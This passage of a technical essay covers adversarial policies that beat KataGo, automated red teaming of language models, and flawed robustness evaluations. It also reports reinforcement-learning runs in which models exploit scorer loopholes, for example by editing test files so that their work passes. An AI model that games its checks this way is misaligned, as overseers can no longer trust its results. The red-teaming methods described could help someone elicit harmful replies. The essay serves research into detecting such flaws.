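The second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

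| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The restriction on passing applied only in the first two rows. Without it, the attacker did slightly better at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it did not find a move that would have saved the game, even with a billion visits.

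The second attacker used 14% of KataGo's training compute and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version trained with 7.6% of the compute already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The best evidence that the attacker was exploiting KataGo rather than outplaying it is that it ranked as a novice on a public Go server and lost to amateurs.

People can carry out the attack too. A Go expert among the researchers studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and he beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. So a person can understand this exploit as a strategy, unlike a pattern of pixels or a string of odd tokens. The attacker itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had not trained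 against.

An attacker's starting weights affected which exploit it learned. Another attacker began as an early KataGo network and learned to exploit a flaw created by the restriction on passing. It set up positions in which KataGo should pass because any move would lose stones. It lost when KataGo played without the restriction.

Lan and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, searched KataGo's inputs directly. They got KataGo to play badly by adding two chosen moves to a board position without substantially changing who was winning. This worked when KataGo used fewer than 50 visits. Policy training found a flaw that persisted at ten million visits, but the trained policy had a whole game to set it up, while the input search could add only two moves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a different kind of input search that looks for game situations in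 which a policy fails. MADRID needs neither gradients nor a trained attacker, so it takes much less compute than the policy-training attack on KataGo.

### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 using 32 visits. After further training with about half as much compute as before, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

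Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

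| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

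The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. That rule rarely matters in ordinary play, so self-play gives the network few examples from which to learn when it does.

The other attacks were all variations on the ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes one that builds a bamboo joint, normally a strong shape, into the ring and then threatens to split the joint. A person who knows the trick would find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defense against one carried over poorly to the next.

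The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the nine-round version of KataGo used 4,096 visits. The win rate of another attacker, described in *Iterated adversarial training*, fell from 91.5% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. This attacker stalls by passing during its first few moves. When KataGo plays white, it could win immediately by passing in reply, but one of its default settings prevents this. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become secure if researchers could produce enough varied attacks with little compute.

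KataGo's main developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. The transformer's losses count against that explanation. It lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer. Combining the two designs seems to help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid network greatly reduces the cyclic attacker's success, although Tseng and colleagues note that it still misjudges some cyclic positions.

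KataGo has since moved to transformers. In July 2026, the KataGo training site announced the first official release that supports them, and self-play switched to them over the following weeks. The run has produced more than 106 million training games, and its highest-rated network is a transformer. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers. Their strength is no reason to expect them to withstand such attacks, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacks beat it.

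### Reading the opponent's internal state

A policy can also learn faster if it receives more information about its target. Casper and colleagues trained three kinds of white-box attacker against each of 20 soccer-playing agents. One received the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well the game was going, another received the activations in the last layer of the target's network, and the third received all of these. The target's estimate of the game is useful because one side's gain is the other's loss, so reversing its sign gives the attacker an estimate of its own prospects.

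All three did better than attackers that saw only the game and kept their lead to the end of training. The two that saw activations gained the most, including the tenfold reduction in training steps mentioned earlier. The attackers each trained for 50 million steps, as many as their targets. Their reward was also more informative than a win or a loss, because they earned points for goals and for moving the ball forward.

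Developers have access to a reward model's activations, which are unavailable to the language policy during ordinary training. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods favor developers because of this access. A test attacker that uses the activations could find flaws that the policy would need a much longer training run to reach.

### How far this carries over to a frozen reward model

The robot experiments show that a policy can learn from game results alone to find extreme exploits, far from anything its victim met in training. The Go experiments show that similar attacks can beat a superhuman program, but the Go attacker learned from much more than results. If it makes about 100 moves in a game and examines 600 continuations before each, it looks at about 60,000 positions, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. By contrast, PPO gives a language policy one score for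 each response it writes.

The two Go attackers played about 92,000 and a million games, and the language-model runs discussed earlier scored 320,000 and 5.3 million replies, so the number of episodes is not the main difference between them. The curriculum of weaker opponents also matters less than it might seem, because the robot attackers trained without one and a reward model's graded scores can serve the same purpose.

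A reward model is frozen, as KataGo was, at least until engineers retrain it on new labels. But the policies trained to beat KataGo lacked the two usual restraints on a language policy, pretrained habits and a KL penalty, and their reward did not discourage bizarre play. The run in which Zhang and colleagues scrambled a policy's vocabulary is much closer to the game experiments, and that policy ended up producing gibberish.

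The attackers also had practically no way to earn a reward except through exploits, because a small network with a fraction of KataGo's training could hardly have won by playing better Go. A language policy can usually raise its score by writing better answers, so training should push it less toward exploits until that improvement slows.

A difference in training suggests that reward models are easier targets than KataGo. In self-play, KataGo had already played millions of games against an opponent trying to beat it, which would have removed most of the easily found exploits. A typical reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, few of which involve replies written to fool it. On the other hand, a Go player makes a hundred or more moves in a game and can lose through a single blunder, while a reward model usually makes only one judgment per reply.

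## Language models trained to find another model's failures

The attackers in these games had no language prior, but developers who test chatbots often use attackers that have one. In red teaming, developers search for prompts that make a frozen target model misbehave, so they can fix the problem before release. A prompt scores highly if a classifier or other judge rates the target's reply as bad. The target and the judge together act as the scorer, so a prompt can get a high score by exploiting either one.

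Developers use three kinds of search to find a model's failures. Sampling draws many prompts from a language model and keeps those that make the target model fail. Gradient search swaps the tokens of a single prompt, much as Wallace and colleagues did to find trigger words. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write prompts that make the target fail, so it is a form of weight-space training.

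### From half a million questions to one word

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. They first sampled 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply. They then used the successful questions as examples in Gopher's prompt and as fine-tuning data, and trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. This reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99.

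| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Sampling with successful examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest KL penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
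| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Training had produced something close to a universal exploit, but in fluent English.

The penalty's weight changed only from 0.4 to 0.3 between the strongest and weakest settings, while the reward's weight rose from 0.6 to 0.7. The earlier formula for the ideal policy shows why this could matter so much. If a question reliably draws a reply with r at 0.99, the ideal policy makes it 1,000 times likelier at the first setting and about 46,000 times likelier at the second. (This ignores the rescaling of rewards during training.)

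Sampling improved considerably without any change to the weights. When a 7-billion-parameter tester was given mainly the most successful questions as examples, 13.4% of its questions drew offensive replies, with no loss of variety. This was nearly the rate of the large tester trained with the strongest penalty. However, 36% of the small tester's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% of the trained tester's, so some of its success came from provoking the chatbot.

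### Rewarding variety

Developers learn little about a chatbot's other faults from a tester that only rewords one question. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained testers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They gave the tester a different goal for each prompt, drawn from 5,000 examples, and let it make several attempts in a row. The reward for each attempt was its success multiplied by other terms, such as its difference from earlier attempts and a penalty for excessive length.

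Multiplying the success and difference scores discourages a tester from neglecting either one. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for difference gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. To measure differences in style, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each prompt's embedding that reflected its goal and compared what remained.

| Tester | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
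|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, penalized for repeating earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded for specific goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Rewarded for specific goals and new styles, several attempts | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

These success rates come from a general classifier of unsafe text. The stricter test was whether the target did what the specific goal described. On that test, the success rate was 0% for the tester trained on success alone, 15% for the tester with specific goals and one attempt, and 3% for the testers trained to make several attempts. The testers had mostly learned to elicit text that the general classifier labeled unsafe and to ignore the goals. The reward averaged the two measures of success, so a prompt that succeeded only on the general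 classifier could still earn half the full reward.

On another task, where the specific goal was the only measure of success, the tester rewarded for new styles succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted model, and overall variety fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. A less exploitable reward seems to have helped, although the tasks also differed in other ways and results varied considerably between runs. Beutel and colleagues warn that a tester may score well by finding flaws in the judge instead of the target. They also note that gradient searches tend to find a narrow set of solutions, so a loss of variety is not unique to training weights.

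### Working backwards from the failure

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, and several universities trained testers they call investigators. An investigator receives a description of a reply and writes a prompt meant to produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, first ran the target, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary prompts and trained a copy of it to guess each prompt from the reply. DPO then favored prompts that made the wanted reply y more probable. The full objective is

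average of log p(y|x) + β₁ · H − β₂ · C

Here p(y|x) is the target's probability of replying y to prompt x. H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when they vary. C is the prompts' average improbability under the target, measured by −log p(x), so it penalizes gibberish. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to p(x) · p(y|x). By Bayes' rule, this probability is p(x|y), the probability that the prompt was x given that the reply was y.

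Investigators trained on reward alone often learned to prompt the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore trained in rounds, penalizing prompts that investigators from earlier rounds were likely to write. Later investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a summary that the desired text would naturally continue.

In one test, the investigator had 25 attempts, all in readable English, to make the target endorse each of 3,600 common misconceptions. The version trained only to guess prompts succeeded on 81.7%, and the full method on 85.2%. Pooling the attempts from three rounds, 75 per misconception, raised the success rate to 93%. More attempts with varied strategies thus added more than reinforcing the best prompts did. The true rates may be lower, because the target model also served as the judge and Li and colleagues saw some exploitation of judges in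 their experiments.

Some failures are too rare for a sampled reward to guide training. Suppose one prompt produces a certain bad reply once in a million tries and another once in 100,000. A tester that samples 100 replies to each will almost certainly see no failures and can't tell which prompt is better. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Transluce's remedy, the propensity bound, which uses a second model to propose bad replies. A standard inequality shows how such a bound can work. If p is the target's distribution of replies, q the second model's, and r(y) a score for how fully reply y shows the behavior, then

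log( average of r under p ) ≥ average under q of [ log r(y) + log p(y) − log q(y) ]

The two sides are equal if q produces replies in proportion to p(y)·r(y). In the example, the right side would then be −13.8 for the first prompt and −11.5 for the second, so the tester could learn that the second was better. This requires access to the target's probability for a proposed reply, which is more information than a score but less than a gradient.

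According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page about companies on a mathematics education site, testers trained with this bound found previously unknown problems in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts.

### Fluent failures and gibberish

A token-gradient search usually doesn't favor tokens that fit the context. If 100 tokens out of a vocabulary of 100,000 would read naturally at some position, a search that ignores grammar will pick one of them only about once in a thousand tries. A language model trained as a tester starts out assigning those 100 tokens much higher probability than the rest.

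The sampling rule also restricts what the tester can write. Perez and colleagues drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability, so no token outside this set could appear. Li and colleagues used a similar rule with a 90% limit, partly to avoid unwanted characters. Training can still make gibberish likely enough to be sampled. When Li and colleagues ran too many rounds of DPO, their investigator began to write gibberish and its success fell sharply, so gibberish from a trained tester is not always an exploit. Li and colleagues suspect that the investigator's training data had become too uniform.

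A realism penalty makes the preference for fluent prompts explicit. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set its weight, β₂, to 0.1. The earlier string of 20 improbable tokens, at 216 nats, then gets a penalty of 21.6, while a fluent prompt of the same length, at 3 nats per token, gets 6. Ignoring the entropy term, the improbable string would have to make the desired reply about six million times likelier than the fluent prompt does to score as high. A gradient search could use the same penalty.

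Readable prompts are not necessarily ones that users would send. Schwettmann points out that an investigator can find which situations cause a failure, but does not measure how often they arise. In later work on this problem, described in Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in mental health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

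Sampling can estimate how often failures will occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a given behavior, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across far more queries than it had tested. The success rate of a model trained to find failures doesn't directly give such an estimate, because training has deliberately changed how often the model produces each prompt.

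### How close training comes, and at what cost

Li and colleagues compared their investigator's results with published figures for a gradient search. On one set of target texts, the investigator succeeded 98.8% of the time and the gradient search 57%. But the 57% figure came from attacks on an older Llama model, using a different split of the data, so the gap doesn't show which method is stronger.

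*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that random token swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones on a Qwen model. Tamber and colleagues found much the same with reward models. So training without the gradient may lose much less for text than for images.

Gradient search still finds important failures. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method that ties an unwanted trait to an invented word, so that removing the word should remove the trait. The paper uses gradient search to look for a 20-token system prompt that brings the trait back, trying 64 single-token swaps at each step. The search succeeded on Gemma and OLMo models but not on Qwen. On Gemma, prompts found using a differently trained model also worked, so the search did not need the tested model's own gradient.

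Those settings allow a rough comparison of how many times each method runs the target. Suppose a gradient search takes 500 steps and tests 64 candidates at each step, which requires 32,000 runs for every wanted reply. In their experiment on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues used a million replies from the target for the first stage of training and scored about 500,000 candidate prompts in the later rounds. Training therefore used as many runs as about 47 separate searches. Their test set contained 4,096 wanted replies, for which separate searches would need 131 million runs. The investigator needed about 1.6 million, including training and 25 attempts at each reply. This count leaves out the computation for updating the investigator's weights, and the two methods may not succeed equally often.

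Training a tester to find a single kind of failure can take far fewer resources. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed tests, testers trained on past exchanges, and testers trained by reinforcement learning on live conversations with the target. With a few thousand queries, live training reached average success rates of 45% on making the target disown a correct answer, 19% on a test of its use of information from earlier in the conversation, and 77% on a third task. Fixed tests found few or no failures in newer models. The live testers were trained without a KL penalty, and a simple version learned to send the same message at every turn until the researchers penalized repetition.

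Training may not be worth the effort if a capable model can already plan a search. *AuditBench* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5, with a set of tools but no training for the task, to look for behaviors that researchers had hidden in target models. Haiku did best with tools that only sampled the target's replies, although other tools let it read or alter the target's internal activations.

A fair comparison between a trained tester and gradient search would use the same target model and judge, and allow both methods equal computation. *TROPT* (2026) runs different token searches under the same limit on computing operations, and counts the work of any helper model toward that limit. Adding a trained tester would require deciding how to divide the computation used to train it among the prompts it later writes. The comparison should also count distinct failures, since Perez and colleagues' most successful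 tester produced mostly questions about being invisible.

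## When a failed attack shows only a weak search

If neither a trained tester nor a gradient search finds a failure, the target may be sound, or both searches may have been poor. Researchers who defend image classifiers have often mistaken a poor search for evidence of a sound target. The methods they developed for telling the two apart mostly carry over to reward models.

### Gradients that mislead the search

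*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference that were supposed to hold even against attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defense had made the classifier's gradient useless for finding them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and one was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

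A gradient can become useless in three ways, each with its own workaround:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step that jumps. One defense turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000 and a slightly larger value gave the same row. The workaround runs the classifier unchanged but computes the slopes as if the jumping step were a smooth one of similar shape. This reduced accuracy under attack from 50% to zero.
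- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. If the classifier randomly resizes each picture, the slopes for one resizing mislead the attack about the next. Averaging the slopes over many random draws solves this. It reduced one defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defense's inventors had called such an attack computationally impossible.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense passes the picture through a long loop of network evaluations, so that the slopes shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attack can instead search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting pictures unchanged.

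Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing for reasons like these:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

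Most signs of a weak search come from comparing an attack with one that should do no better. The original results for the ones-and-zeros defense included such a sign. With adversarial training added, the gradient attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made against another classifier reduced it to 67%. The improved attack then reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

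### Attacks designed for one defense

By 2020, researchers proposing a new defense nearly always tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defenses they chose, using only well-known tools.

One defense kept the largest activations in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This makes the loss jump between tiny plateaus, so the slope at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss on the next plateau. With adversarial training added, the network reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the local slope over 20,000 random perturbations. The defense had made adversarial training worse, because a network trained against a weak attack learns to resist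 only that attack. Similarly, engineers who repair a reward model with exploits from a weak search risk making it resistant only to that search.

A search can also fail because it maximizes the wrong quantity. Another defense rejected images if the classifier was unusually confident about them or if noise easily changed its answer. Standard attacks often produce such images, and the defense reportedly caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even with noise added, and the defense caught none of these altered images.

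*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass language-model defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

### Checking a search on a planted flaw

Laboratories check that a disease test works by running it on a sample known to contain the disease, called a positive control. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) designed a positive control for attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each picture, they replace only the last layer of the defended classifier. They train the new layer to give one label to the picture and its near neighbors and another label to some points at the edge of the permitted ball. Those edge points are adversarial examples by construction, so a competent attack should find one.

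The attacks used in the original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. One attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, and its code let part of the network change during the attack. After that error was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed every time, and the real defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

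Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the control and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guessing with about the same number of tries doesn't do much worse, the control is too easy to be informative. A faulty evaluation can still pass the control. One passed because its attack worked. But the researchers had set the attack to push inputs away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

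*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two leading text attacks of the time on cases where brute force had already found a solution. The attacks solved 11% and 3% of these cases, so their low success against chatbots was little evidence that the chatbots were robust.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows how these checks work in practice on image classifiers trained with REINFORCE. The network guesses a label and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half the time, the training procedure replaces the guess with a random label to encourage exploration. Reinforcement learning trains the target of the attack, not the attacker, so the study doesn't test whether policy training finds exploits. But it does raise the possibility that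 a scorer's training could make a gradient search look weaker than it should.

The table gives the accuracy of two small networks on CIFAR10 photographs, one trained by supervised learning and the other by reinforcement learning. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes the Square Attack.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Gradient attack, straight-line length up to 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
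| Gradient attack, each pixel value up to 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Gradient attack, each pixel value up to 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| AutoAttack, lowest accuracy | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial pictures made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The second row gives the headline result, but the rows below it undermine that result. Pictures transferred from another network did far more damage than a direct gradient attack, which is one of the five warning signs. Another is that raising the length limit from 0.5 to 7.0 reduced the second network's accuracy only from 71.2% to 55.8%.

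At a length limit of 3.5, accuracy under the length-limited attack was 65.5%, far above the true figure. A CIFAR10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers. If each changes by at most 16/255, the length of the whole change is at most (16/255) × √3,072 = 3.48, so every picture that the 16/255 attack can produce also lies within the 3.5 limit. That attack reduced accuracy to 4.2%, so true accuracy at the 3.5 limit can be no higher than about 4%.

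The attack was also a poor test of ordinary networks. At a limit of 3.5, it left the supervised network with 14.3% accuracy, although the 16/255 attack had already reduced it to 0.3%. The attack failed its positive control because a larger supervised network with no defense kept 46.1% accuracy at a limit of 7.0.

To find out why the search failed, Zou and colleagues compared the gradients at successive steps. These pointed in similar directions on the supervised network, with a cosine of about 0.8, but on the other network the cosine was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid one another. With steps of length 0.3, the attack reaches the limit of 7.0 in 24 steps if they all point the same way, but 250 steps in unrelated directions typically carry it only 0.3 × √250 = 4.7. They also cite the other network's smaller gradients, but this attack rescales every gradient to the same length, so their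 size alone shouldn't slow it down.

Together, the study's tests separate robustness from misleading gradients, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone does not remove the adversarial examples. They make a stronger case for combining it with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the combination kept 32.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 19.6% for supervised adversarial training. But the advantage shrank to about one percentage point on two harder datasets, and the reinforcement learning runs lasted 20 times as many epochs, which may explain part of the advantage.

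### Training runs without visible hacking

A policy-training run can miss a scorer's flaws for similar reasons. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update for a prompt is close to zero when the model's replies get nearly the same score. The same is true of PPO. If a pass-or-fail scorer accepts only one reply in a million, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.5 when half the replies pass. Training therefore gets almost no signal toward an exploit that rare, even if the exploit would earn the maximum score.

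The length of the run matters too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setup, the model could write the function that tested its own code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the replies exploited the loophole. Onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of replies per problem and chance. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner.

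Four orderings that Deng and colleagues picked with a simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four baseline orderings of the same problems. The scorer was equally flawed in all of them, so a run that stopped between the two onsets would have shown hacking under one ordering but not the other. Repeating the run only partly solves the problem, because the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five more runs of the same recipe by 23.5% on average.

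The policy's starting point can matter even more. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to combine numbers to reach a target and could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in fewer than 200 of them (1.2%). After the same reinforcement learning, two of the six cheated in more than 80% of their replies at the peak, while others cheated only occasionally and one hardly at all.

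One of the two models eventually cheated 96% of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the process, its rate stayed near zero. The scorer was the same both times, so the low rate in the second run reflected what the model had learned beforehand. They also point out that a model too weak to pass any visible test would appear never to cheat, but this would not show that it was robust.

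A tight KL penalty or poor exploration can hide flaws as well.

### A procedure for testing a clean result

The following checks are for a run that has finished without anyone finding hacking. They relax or replace the restraints on the search one at a time, roughly from the smallest change to the original run to the largest.

1. Plant a known exploit. Give the scorer a bonus for a harmless phrase that the starting policy rarely writes, and repeat the run without other changes. If the policy doesn't pick up the phrase, the run was too weak to find flaws that rare, and its clean result says little about them. If it does, the run can find flaws that are at least as common and as well rewarded. A phrase that appears once in 1,000 replies would be a demanding control for a run of 320,000 replies. The policy would write it about 320 times by chance, close to the 300 or so accepted samples that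 preceded exploitation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*.
2. Train for longer, with several random seeds and more replies per prompt. If hacking appears, the original run had simply stopped before onset. If it doesn't, the clean result now covers runs of the new length. (The ordinary baseline of Bukharin and colleagues lasted only 150 steps in their simulated experiment.)
3. Lower the KL penalty in stages, down to zero. Exploits that appear only under a weak penalty show that the penalty was protecting a flawed scorer. If quality holds up without any penalty, something else kept the run clean.
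4. Draw N replies per prompt from the starting model, with N as large as the budget allows, and read the top scorers. This involves no weight updates, so a badly tuned optimizer can't hide a flaw. If the winners are bad but the trained policy looks fine, training was the weaker search, much as when random sampling beats a gradient attack. If the winner for a prompt is good, exploits that outscore it are probably rarer than about 3 in N for that prompt.
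5. Train a policy with a hostile objective like that of Bukharin and colleagues, which uses a second judge. Success proves that the scorer has flaws, including some that ordinary training may not have reached. Failure is weak evidence if the scorer and the second judge learned from similar data.
6. Search with the scorer's gradient, once freely and once with a penalty for improbable text. Fluent exploits are a reason to repair the scorer before training again. If only gibberish turns up, the language prior may keep the policy away from it, at least in short runs. If the search finds nothing, try it on the planted phrase and check the five warning signs before trusting it.
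7. Have an independent judge grade the highest-scoring outputs from every step. The judge can be a group of people or a model with different training data. For a known loophole, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers a more direct check, which counts a reply as hacking if it earns the reward but fails once the loophole is gone. If the judge rejects outputs that the scorer rates highly, they are probably exploits. If the judge approves of them, the scores may be deserved, or the judge may share the scorer's blind spots. Mixing some known exploits into the sample gives the judge a positive control of its own.

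### Whether the strongest attack matters

One could object that the later steps test for something irrelevant to a training run, which has a fixed budget, usually gets only scores, and begins with a model that writes ordinary text. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, since a defense that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust. That rule is sensible for an attacker who can always try harder, but a training run is more limited. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* makes a related distinction between defending against realistic adversaries and measuring a system's worst case.

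The objection is right about individual runs. Tamber and colleagues' policies improved on balance even when trained with reward models of a kind that input search almost always fooled. A high-scoring gibberish string is therefore not enough reason to cancel a run.

When a policy does not produce strings that exploit its scorer, engineers have reason to find out what is preventing it. They can stop training early if exploits first appear in longer runs, or keep the penalty if exploits first appear without it. Either protection may disappear when someone reuses the scorer for a longer run or a more capable policy.

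The objection also assumes that one attack is strongest in every respect. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search failed on the Qwen reward model, but policy training succeeded because only the policy could leave the solution out. A search with more information can still have fewer options than the policy, so a policy may still learn to exploit the reward model even when the search fails.
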